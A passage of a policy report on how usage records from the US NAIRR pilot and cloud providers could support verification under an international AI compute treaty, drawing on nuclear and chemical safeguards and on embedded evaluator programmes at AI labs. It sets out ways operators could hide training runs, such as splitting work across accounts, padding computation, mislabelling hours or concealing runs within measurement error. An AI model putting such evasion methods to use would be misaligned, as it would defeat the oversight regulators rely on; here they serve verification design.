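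Converting tokens into computation requires knowing the size of the model. A common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each weight the model uses. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, the model in the request. If it used 100 billion weights for each token, a year of this service would take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI needed to train GPT-3. If it used ten times as many weights, the service would take ten times as many operations, and only OpenAI could say which estimate is closer.

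The request also has the gateway problem, because OpenAI's bill would show one customer in place of the data service's many users.

### What a cloud company can see without reading the work

A cloud company can learn more about a customer's usage than the bill shows, without opening the customer's files. It can see how many GPUs the customer has, how they are connected and how long they run. It can also measure their power draw, which rises when the chips are busy, and the amount of data moving between machines.

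These measurements often reveal the type of work. In an ordinary training run, the GPUs calculate for a moment, exchange their results, and repeat the cycle many thousands of times. Power and traffic therefore follow a regular pattern that can last for weeks, with a burst of writing to storage each time the program saves a copy of the model. A chatbot's servers are busier when its users are awake, and they send those users a stream of short answers.

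How much more the company can see depends on the service it sells. On a managed AI platform, the company's software starts the job and can usually read the counters that measure each chip's activity. A customer who rents a whole server controls its operating system and might not install the company's monitoring tools. The company still has the power and network readings, but it may have to estimate utilisation (the share of a chip's top speed that a program achieves).

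Newer training methods make it harder to guess whether a customer is training a model or running inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Generating the answers is inference, and it can take most of the computing. A customer who wanted to hide a training run could also split it between accounts or add pointless work to disrupt its regular pattern of computing use.

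Even a correct guess from power readings might not help NSF much. The readings could show that a team approved to study tumour scans was training a model on 64 GPUs, but NSF's reviewers had approved that. Training a language model instead might produce a slightly different pattern, which an engineer who knew what to look for might notice. More likely, the engineer would have to ask the team or look at its files to find out.

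There is no public sign that companies send this kind of data to the pilot. Mass Open Cloud does share its telemetry with researchers, but it is a university-based cloud and has fewer commercial secrets to protect.

### From dollars to operations

If the pilot's only record showed that a team had spent the full $3.5 million of Azure credits available under Microsoft's Deep Partnership, how much training could those credits have paid for?

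At $3 per H100 GPU-hour, the credits buy about 1.2 million GPU-hours, or 4.2 billion GPU-seconds. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training. Real programs spend much of their time moving data, so suppose the team gets 40% of that speed. That gives about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

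Both assumptions could easily be wrong. The cost of renting an H100 depends on the provider, the region and how long the customer commits to renting it. NVIDIA valued the computing it donated at roughly $4 per GPU-hour. Utilisation depends on the team's skill and the model.

| Case | Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours bought | Utilisation | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | $7 | 0.5 million | 20% | 4 × 10²³ |
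| Middle | $3 | 1.2 million | 40% | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| High | $2 | 1.75 million | 50% | 3 × 10²⁴ |

The high estimate is almost nine times the low one, with price accounting for a factor of 3.5 and utilisation for a factor of 2.5. An itemised bill would remove the uncertainty about price, because it would show how many hours the team rented and on which machines. Readings from the chips would remove most of the uncertainty about utilisation. The pilot could therefore make its estimate far more precise without seeing the team's code.

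The true figure could exceed even the high case. The H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for much of their training. A team with Azure credits could also choose newer chips, which can do more arithmetic per dollar.

The team could have spent the whole $3.5 million on storage, ordinary processors and queries to existing models, and trained nothing. The central record is therefore consistent with any amount of training compute from zero to several times what GPT-3 used.

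### Can anyone outside the provider check?

For a university machine, the central record usually shows which project ran a job, on how many nodes and for how long, but it doesn't show what the job produced. For a company's donated cloud, the record shows only what the company chose to report.

University centres' usage records are easier to test. ACCESS already measures the performance of its machines with application kernels, small standard programs that it runs at intervals. It could test the usage records in the same way, by running a job of known size and checking that the right record arrives. This would soon catch a centre that logged jobs wrongly, but not one that recorded the test jobs correctly and left out other users' jobs.

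An auditor could look for missing jobs by comparing recorded GPU-hours with the machine's capacity. Expanse's 136 H100s can supply 97,920 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the records showed 70,000, the other 28,000 or so would have been idle, under repair or unrecorded. The centre's electricity readings would help tell these apart, since a busy H100 uses several times as much power as an idle one. The auditor would need records for every user of the machine, including those who got access outside NAIRR.

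Outside researchers can do some checking, because ACCESS offers individual job records as well as totals through XDMoD's export tools. They could look for overlapping jobs that together needed more nodes than the machine has, or for a project that kept computing after its allocation ended. These checks would still only compare the centre's figures with each other.

Comparing reported usage with capacity would not show an outsider that a large cloud company had left, say, 100,000 GPU-hours out of its report to the pilot. NAIRR users are a tiny fraction of the company's customers, and it does not publish how many GPUs each of its data centres has or how busy they are.

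Researchers probably hold the best independent evidence. Training programs usually log each step, with the time and the number of GPUs, and customers can see their own spending on the company's website. The pilot could ask a random sample of teams for both and compare them with the company's report. This would take little effort and catch most honest mistakes, but it would miss a team that ran something it should not have and edited its logs, unless the company's figures were accurate and the pilot received them in enough detail to notice the difference.

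Nobody, including the Operations Center, currently has a stated duty to audit providers' logs. In its solicitation for the center, NSF asks for metrics on NAIRR's operations and suggests counting users, students served and parts of the country reached. The new portal must let people view usage information "such as user research abstracts, science fields and institutions". NSF says it may separately fund a body to evaluate the whole programme, and the center would have to share information with it. That body would be a natural place for an auditor, but it could examine a company's logs only with the company's permission.

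## What accounting under an AI treaty would have to show

No treaty in force limits how much computing anyone may use to develop AI, so there is no official standard for the records such a treaty would need. The best guides are the reporting systems under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and a growing number of proposals for AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, borrowed principles from both weapons treaties.

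Treaty-grade accounting means keeping records that are complete and checkable enough for another government to rely on when it judges compliance. The precedents and proposals suggest five tests for such records.

| Test | What the other government needs to know | How the records could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | The records include all the computing that the treaty covers | A company reports nine data centres and leaves out a tenth |
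| Correctness | The entries are true | The company reports the tenth but describes a training run there as customer service |
| Timeliness | The records arrive while there is still time to act | An annual report reveals a run that finished eight months earlier |
| Independent checking | Someone outside the company has tested the entries against evidence the company does not control | An auditor compares the company's report only with the company's own logs |
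| State responsibility | A government answers for private operators on its territory | The government replies that the data centre is private and that it has no right to look inside |

Records can be correct without being complete. Until the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, concentrated on the material that countries declared. Then undeclared material was found at undeclared sites in some of those countries, most famously Iraq. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether declarations were complete, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access in countries that accept it.

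Independent checking also comes in degrees. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used internal evidence from Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had seen that evidence, so this was a real check. But a foreign government would have to trust METR about much of it, and a rival power would probably want its own inspectors, or at least inspectors it had helped to appoint.

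### Nuclear material accounting

Several researchers have used the IAEA as a model. Krawec (2026) went through the agency's tools one at a time in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. The central tool is a form of bookkeeping.

The agency divides nuclear sites into "material balance areas", where the operator can measure what enters, what leaves and what remains. The procedure for each area is as follows:

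1. The operator measures the stock at the start of the period.
2. It logs every increase, including deliveries and any material produced on site.
3. It logs every decrease, including shipments, measured waste and radioactive decay.
4. At the end of the period, it measures the stock again.
5. Inspectors compare the books with the measured stock.

The result is a single number:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

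Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. Its books show 520 kg. If the operator finds only 518 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for.

How worrying a discrepancy in nuclear material accounts is depends on the plant. If the material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the discrepancy should be zero, and any other figure needs investigation. A plant that handles powders or liquids will nearly always have a small discrepancy because measurements are imprecise, so the operator also calculates how large a discrepancy measurement error could explain.

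Inspectors check the operator's figures by comparing the plant's accounts with its operating records, and both with the government's reports. They also count items, take samples, and test the operator's instruments on reference materials that the agency supplies. The agency matches one site's shipments with another's receipts, so a false entry may need a second false entry elsewhere.

The IAEA sets its goals by quantity and time. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The conversion time is how long it would take to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon if the facilities already exist.

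| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

According to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, the quantity goal is to be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity of material during the balance period, usually a year. The timeliness goal covers someone who takes that much at once. It requires extra checks during the year, with more frequent checks for material that is nearly ready for a weapon.

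The method works less well at very large plants. The agency expects an error of about 1% when a plant that separates plutonium closes its balance. If the plant handled 1,000 kg in a year, the error would be about 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The balance alone could not reliably reveal the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

Operators can also cheat by overstating their waste, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrowing material from another site until the inspectors leave. Several of these tricks have close equivalents in computing.

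### The balance for computing

For a data centre, the balance would be:

available GPU-hours = declared use + idle time + downtime + unexplained remainder

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose the operator declares 6.1 million hours of use, 600,000 idle and 300,000 lost to repairs and other downtime. That leaves 200,000 GPU-hours unaccounted for, which is less than 3% of the total but enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-3.

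A remainder of zero would not prove much either, because the operator could have recorded the missing 200,000 hours as downtime, just as a nuclear plant can overstate its waste. An inspector would need power readings or other independent evidence that the machines were out of use.

The nuclear method suits chips much better than hours, because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. A data centre's opening stock of GPUs, plus deliveries, minus removals, should exactly equal its closing stock. A treaty would probably need to account for both, using the chip count to establish how many hours were available and the balance of hours to show how the operator had used them.

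The analogy with plutonium accounting fails when inspectors check computing hours. They can weigh undiverted plutonium at the end of the year, but an hour of computing is gone once it has passed, so there is no closing stock to measure. Unless an instrument recorded the hour at the time, inspectors have to infer its use from what it produced.

Inspectors can sometimes check a past training run using the data, code and saved copies of the model that it leaves behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a check in which inspectors rerun parts of a declared training run on computers they trust and compare the results. This can show that the declared run took place, but it reveals nothing about a run whose files the operator deleted or moved. A model is also far easier to move than plutonium, because anyone with access can copy it to another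 country and leave the original intact.

A GPU-hour is also a looser unit than a kilogram. Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. One of their methods starts with the declared work and calculates how many hours it should have taken:

GPU-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (the chip's top speed per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose a developer uses 200,000 H100-hours, all on declared work, at 40% utilisation. If the inspector assumes that a good team would reach 50%, the declared work accounts for only 160,000 hours, and the developer has to explain the other 40,000. If the inspector assumes 40% but the developer can secretly reach 50%, it can finish the declared work in 160,000 hours and use the other 40,000 for something else.

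Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high utilisation, which makes cheating harder but causes more false alarms. They suggest helping honest operators to run their programs more efficiently, possibly with compensation. Inspectors could also compare measured power use and data traffic with the pattern expected from the declared work. A cheat might learn to imitate that pattern with fewer chips, and Baker and colleagues think researchers need to test how easy this would be.

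### How company records become a government's declaration

Nuclear and chemical treaties bind governments, but much of the evidence of compliance comes from companies. The United States has rules for compiling company records into national reports.

Companies that hold enriched uranium or plutonium need a licence, usually from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under 10 CFR part 74, a company that transfers a gram or more of either must report it by the end of the next working day, and the recipient must report within ten days. Licensees also file regular balance reports and stock lists in a standard computer-readable format. If material is stolen, they must tell the NRC within one hour of discovering the loss. Part 75 covers the US agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), including design information, reports to the agency and inspections.

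The Chemical Weapons Convention covers more of ordinary industry. Commerce Department regulations require plants to file annual declarations if they exceed set amounts of certain chemicals. For producers of phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year. The government combines these declarations into a national one for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague.

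| What joins the company to the treaty | Nuclear material | Chemicals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal duty | An NRC licence and the regulations behind it | A 1998 statute and Commerce Department regulations |
| Standard forms | Transfer reports, balance reports and stock lists | Annual declarations for each plant |
| Inspector access | The IAEA may inspect facilities it selects from a US list | The OPCW may inspect declared plants, and US officials can seek a warrant if an owner refuses |
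| Penalties | Fines, loss of the licence, and prosecution for wilful violations | Fines and prosecution |

Under both systems, the duty to report comes from having the material or carrying out the activity. A company that received uranium as a gift would have to report it just as if it had paid, and leaving a government programme would not end that duty.

The IAEA has a four-character code that describes each batch of nuclear material by its physical form, chemical form, container and condition. Without common formats like this, inspectors could not easily match a shipment from one country with a receipt in another. An AI treaty would need similar agreement on what counts as one GPU, one run and one hour of downtime.

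The American nuclear example has an important weakness as a precedent because the United States, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, offers facilities for inspection voluntarily. The agency tries only to detect whether anyone has withdrawn material from safeguards at the facilities it selects. For most states without nuclear weapons, it also tries to show that the state's declaration covers the whole country, but it does not do this for the United States. A treaty that let the leading AI powers choose which data centres to offer would fail the completeness test.

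The chemical treaty is a better precedent because it applies the same basic rules to all its members. But when Congress wrote the treaty into US law, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Governments would presumably want similar exceptions for military data centres, and each exception would leave a gap in the records.

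Companies would worry about trade secrets, and the nuclear system has at least a partial answer. If a government asks, inspectors can draw a special balance area around a commercially sensitive process and measure what goes in and out without studying the process itself. Inspectors could draw a similar boundary around a cluster in a data centre and meter it without reading the code. But the meters would show only how much computing the company had done, and a treaty might also restrict what the computing was for.

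### What the AI proposals ask of operators

Baker and colleagues propose one of the most detailed plans. Organisations that own or use thousands of advanced AI chips over several months, including cloud companies, would declare what clusters they own and how they use them. The usage declarations would include model weights, training data, code and, where a check required it, utilisation figures, which is far more than a cloud bill or scheduler log contains.

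Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- the declared work really took place;
- the work followed the treaty's rules;
- known data centres did no large undeclared work;
- nobody had a large hidden cluster.

A country that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks, so Baker and colleagues judge a system by its weakest check. Perfect logs from every known data centre would do little to show that a country was complying if it also had a secret one.

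No company would hand its model weights to a rival government, so under the plan the weights and code would stay inside computers that both sides had confirmed were secure. Those computers would output little more than a verdict on compliance. Electricity meters on the servers would help count the hours, and inspectors could read them on site while the owner watched, as the IAEA does with some of its instruments.

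Much of this technology does not exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the methods based on chips and sensors until research progresses substantially. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could begin sooner, since a large AI project employs hundreds of people who might notice a false declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to send employees regularly to a building that the inspectors control, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informer.

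If an inspector finds an illegal run on a rented cluster, the customer, the cloud company or the host government might be responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest that cloud companies and host governments should have to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice, and that failure to report could count as evidence of complicity. A government would then have a strong reason to know what its cloud companies were doing.

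*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford's Martin School, compares several possible agreements. The researchers chose pessimistic assumptions about the technology and politics, according to the think tank IAPS, which contributed to the work, and still found workable ways to verify some agreements. They think detailed rules for mobile devices, such as AI-enabled weapons, would face severe political difficulties. Data centres are easier because they are large and stay in one place. The researchers also argue that governments can make a later agreement cheaper and less risky by starting research and changing policy now.

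The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban its members from developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "by any means". It would allow some AI infrastructure only under international supervision, and only treaty members could own or operate the chips involved. An operator would therefore have to accept supervision to have the chips.

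The draft argues that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. If that is right, records that catch nine violations out of ten are not good enough. A treaty meant only to slow development could tolerate more mistakes, because one missed training run would weaken the agreement without defeating its purpose. Governments would have to choose between these aims before they could decide how accurate the accounts must be.

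*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) was written for AI companies that want to prove they are slowing down, but its method is the closest to the balance equation. A company would log all its GPU-hours, recording the user, chip type, time and purpose. It would estimate its idle time and downtime, convert hours on different chips to a common unit, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. The company would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had classified as unrelated to making its models more capable.

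Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand serious attempts to cheat. With stronger auditing, they think the error could be limited to about 6%. Even an error of that size raises the same problem as the plutonium plant. If a company had the equivalent of 500,000 H100s and the error applied to all its computing, 6% would be about 22 million GPU-hours a month. At 40% utilisation, that is 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the company could hide an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations within the error in a little over three months.

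Some companies have started to publish figures voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a breakdown of how the company allocates its computing, and Anthropic plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures. Publishing them is useful practice for a treaty and tests whether the categories make sense. But Anthropic chose what to measure and can stop publishing, so this reporting does not meet the test of state responsibility.

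Even excellent compute accounts would give governments only part of the information they want. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's broader view of verification includes what a system can do and whether its developer tested it properly for safety. GPU-hours help identify the runs that deserve this scrutiny.

### How small a run must count

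Many AI rules depend on a threshold for training compute. Executive Order 14110, which created the NAIRR pilot, also required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that applied until the government set another. California uses the same figure in SB 53, its frontier AI law.

That threshold now looks too high for a treaty. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a LessWrong forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A treaty that counted only runs above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have missed most of the models a leading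 developer released that year.

backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on counting compute, because smaller clusters are harder to find and watch. Another commenter thought it would shorten any pause, since secret projects would need less time to catch up.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to the same post, partly disagreed. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and Nesov thinks the largest probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. The important figure for a treaty is how much computing the dangerous abilities require. Nesov guessed that one of the company's strongest models needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods had cut this by a factor of three, to 10²⁶. On those figures, a threshold somewhat below 10²⁶ would still catch an attempt to match that model.

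That objection is fair for 2026 but gets weaker if methods keep improving. The table starts from Nesov's 10²⁶. It assumes that the chips run at 40% utilisation and, purely for illustration, that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year.

| Year | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s that could supply them in one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 10²⁶ | 7,900 |
| 2027 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2,600 |
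| 2028 | 10²⁵ | 880 |
| 2029 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 290 |

By the last row of the table, the treaty would have to cover university machines such as DeltaAI, which has 456 GPUs. Even fewer GPUs would be needed with newer chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and doubt that any agreement could hold back a fixed level of ability forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems and give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up.

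A lower threshold would bring in many more operators, including universities and hospitals that pose little danger, and the smaller violations it covers would be harder to tell apart from measurement error. Instead of compute, governments could limit how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, a measure that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed as a basis for voluntary limits. But Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage. A limit based on it alone would miss any ability that stage added.

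Governments could also record small runs without restricting or inspecting all of them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a producer must declare its output if it makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, but routine inspections apply only to sites that make more than 200 tonnes. An AI treaty might require a short report on any run above 10²⁴ operations, for example, and reserve inspections for much larger ones.

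The reports would have to name the model being trained as well as the computing hours used. Otherwise a developer could train a model in 20 stages of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, each on a different company's cloud, and pass the weights from one stage to the next. Every cloud company could report its stage accurately, and no single report would show that the developer had used 10²⁶ operations on one model.

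## Whether divided authority could meet that standard

The usage records that NAIRR produces today would probably not satisfy a foreign government, at least for the systems that companies run. The argument goes as follows:

1. A government can rely on another country's usage records only if someone can see all the computing, someone can compel corrections, and a binding duty connects the two.
2. On company-run NAIRR resources, the company sees the computing and the programme sets the conditions.
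3. No public contract, regulation or statute firmly obliges the company to give the programme complete records or to correct wrong ones.
4. Records from company-run NAIRR resources would therefore not satisfy a foreign government.

### Does accounting need all three?

Divided authority works under the nuclear and chemical treaties, where companies keep the records, federal agencies enforce the rules and international inspectors check the results. But the law connects these bodies by requiring the companies to report, so the precedents support the premise.

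The premise asks too much by requiring someone to see all the computing. Nuclear inspectors accept some measurement error, and a foreign government mainly needs to know that whatever the records miss is too small to matter. For NAIRR alone, any missed computing may already be that small. A full year of the five university systems with H100-class chips, all the GPU-hours that NVIDIA and Voltage Park pledged, and Microsoft's $20 million spent at $3 per GPU-hour come to about 25 million GPU-hours. If one team got all of it and reached 40% utilisation, it could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law.

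That is reassuring for now, but it would be less so if the computing needed for dangerous abilities fell by two-thirds each year. The same companies run far larger clouds for paying customers. If they can't produce trustworthy records for a small public programme, it is hard to see why a rival would trust their records for those clouds.

A government could instead rely on its own intelligence, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they used satellites to count each other's missile launchers. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show who is using the chips inside it or for what.

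### Who sees and who sets conditions?

For donated Azure credits and OpenAI tokens, broadly, the company sees how the resources are used and the programme sets the conditions. This division fits CloudBank less well, because a university team monitors spending there. It does not apply to DeltaAI, where the university that runs the machine sees the jobs and is accountable to its federal funder.

The Operations Center will probably not change this much. NSF requires it to "regularly engage" with the companies' technical staff to keep track of what is available and what problems users have. NSF may also demand monthly or quarterly reports from the center, but not from the companies. By submitting an annual report to NSF, the center's director certifies that its contents are accurate and complete. If the report includes a company's usage totals, the director will vouch for figures the center has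 no stated right to check.

### Does anything bind the companies?

Under the pilot's call for proposals, providers are already expected to report usage, but the call sets no deadline, accuracy standard or penalty. The companies' private agreements with NSF may be stricter, which would help NSF. But a foreign government can't rely on a clause it has never read, so NSF would have to publish it or show it to that government in confidence.

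A better objection is that billing gives a cloud company reason to count hours accurately, since it loses money if it undercounts and gets complaints from customers if it overcounts. Donated credits presumably run through the same meters as paid ones, so the company's count of hours is probably accurate even when nobody pays.

Billing is good evidence that the entries are correct, but it is poor evidence that they are complete. Invoices don't show what customers ran on the computing they rented. A company that trains a model on its own chips also has no need to invoice itself. It may keep excellent internal accounts, but no customer will dispute them, and large training runs of this kind are the ones a treaty would most need to cover.

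I think the argument succeeds for donated clouds and hosted models if the other government is a rival, though a close ally might accept NSF's word. The argument fails for university clusters, although a rival would still want to send inspectors.

### A cluster and a pool of credits

DeltaAI has 456 H100s, according to Dahan and colleagues, so it has 456 × 24 × 30 = 328,320 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. An auditor can subtract all the GPU-hours the university reports from that total. The figures below are invented, except for the total.

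| Entry | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- |
| NAIRR projects | 90,000 |
| ACCESS projects | 150,000 |
| The university's other users | 30,000 |
| Idle time | 30,000 |
| Repairs and other downtime | 15,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 13,320 |
| Total available | 328,320 |

The remainder is about 4% of the total. At 40% utilisation it would supply 2 × 10²² operations, roughly a fifteenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. NAIRR's records alone would not be enough to calculate the remainder, because they cover only 90,000 of the hours.

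DeltaAI is an easy case because its GPUs are all of one type. Argonne's AI testbed has four chip architectures, and each would need its own balance. Dahan and colleagues list another NAIRR resource, a high-throughput computing service called PATh, as having "32+" GPUs. Without an exact number, the auditor could not calculate how many hours were available.

Cloud credits aren't tied to fixed machines. An auditor can check that a team's $50,000 award equals the sum of what the team spent, what expired and what is left, but that check is only in dollars. At $3 an hour, the credits could buy about 16,700 GPU-hours. If the company reports that the team used 5,000 GPU-hours and spent the rest of the credits on storage, an auditor can't test this by counting chips, because the same GPUs may serve another customer the next day.

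The auditor could try to account for all the GPU-hours in the data centre. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs has 72 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. Even if the auditor could explain 99% of them, the remaining 720,000 would be 43 times what the team's credits could have bought. The auditor could detect a large hidden training run this way, but would learn almost nothing about one NAIRR project.

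Hosted models are harder still, because one GPU often processes several customers' requests at once, and the company would need a formula just to divide each GPU-hour among them.

A company can avoid the problem by setting machines aside. A 32-node DGX cluster reserved for NAIRR would have 256 GPUs and provide 184,320 GPU-hours in a 30-day month, and an auditor could check it the same way as DeltaAI. The main cost is idle time. If the cluster sat unused for a fifth of the month, the company would forgo about $150,000 of computing at the $4 per GPU-hour implied by NVIDIA's valuation.

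### What the treaty would have to cover

Few companies would reserve machines for every small award, so a treaty would have to cover each company's entire cloud. The company would declare all the GPU-hours in its data centres, whoever used them, and label those used for NAIRR, but an error in the labels would not change the total.

The NAIRR label would still matter if the treaty exempted research. Governments would have good reasons to exempt it, since most university projects pose little danger and universities can't easily afford a compliance department. But a company close to its limit could then label 500,000 hours of its own training as NAIRR use, and the total would still add up.

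Divided authority would help here. The company reports the hours, but the pilot makes the awards and publishes them. If NAIRR's awards on the company's cloud came to only 200,000 GPU-hours, the company could not credibly claim 500,000 exempt hours. To hide the false claim, someone would have to add false awards to the public list. A rival that suspected NSF of helping the company could look up the professors named on the list.

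This check is weaker for awards in dollars. Depending on the price, $50,000 buys anywhere from about 7,000 to 25,000 GPU-hours.

The award list also can't show whether a team did the research that earned the exemption. The team that switched from tumour scans to a general-purpose language model would keep its NAIRR label. Exempting small runs, whoever carried them out, would be safer than exempting NAIRR. The pilot sets no limit on the size of requests, so an exemption for the whole programme would have no limit either.

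### Outside evaluators on company terms

Two AI companies are already testing how much outsiders can learn when the company sets most of the terms. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

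This kind of access can produce findings a company may not welcome. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But after seeing a private version of the report and extensive other data, they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. METR published that disagreement even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information.

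Redaction was a bigger problem in METR's broader study of AI research at Anthropic, because the company removed most of the key evidence. METR could still disclose whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, probably because the review was a lighter exercise based only on the internal risk report and so contained less that Anthropic wanted to hide. Evaluators who see more may well be able to publish a smaller share of what they see.

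OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms for a six-week project:

- OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access;
- Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused;
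- OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information;
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally;
- the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce takes no payment for the work and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project that placed six people inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule would be a serious weakness under a treaty. If an engineer told an inspector about an undeclared cluster, the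 company could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it, unless the inspector found other evidence.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the programme's scope was too narrow and that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

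Gyges (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But a bank supervisor's access comes from law, and the bank can't end it. Gyges wrote before the October announcement, but METR's access still depends on Anthropic's agreement. Gyges is right on this point, and NAIRR has the same problem with its donors.

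Redaction could damage usage records even more than safety reports. An evaluator can publish a conclusion about risk and leave out some of the evidence, but if a company removes its idle time from a published balance, nobody else can calculate the remainder. Anthropic gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information, so a dispute over redacting these records is easy to foresee.

A partial solution is to let the auditor see every figure but publish only the share of GPU-hours left unaccounted for. Competitors would learn very little from a statement that a company had accounted for 98% of its GPU-hours. The full accounts could go to an inspectorate that both governments had helped to appoint, instead of a committee of the company's own foundation.

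### Four remedies

| Remedy | Who could adopt it | Main cost | How a company could avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting clauses in contribution agreements | The programme office and each company | Negotiation, and possibly the loss of some donors | Refuse to sign, or stop donating |
| A common record format | NAIRR-OC, with the programme office's support | A few weeks of engineering for each provider | Ignore it, unless a clause requires it |
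| Outside audit | NSF and the companies | Salaries and secure access | Refuse access to its logs |
| A duty in law | Congress | Compliance across the industry, and years of political work | Challenge the law in court, or move chips abroad |

#### Reporting clauses

A clause could require a company to report each project's GPU-hours and chip type every month, keep the underlying logs for three years, and correct errors within 30 days. The programme office could add this clause without waiting for Congress because it already has the stated power to set conditions on membership. CloudBank is a good place to start because NSF pays for the computing there.

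The only obvious penalty for donors is removal from the programme. A clause would therefore improve the records of companies that want to cooperate, but it would not force a company with something to hide to comply.

#### A common record format

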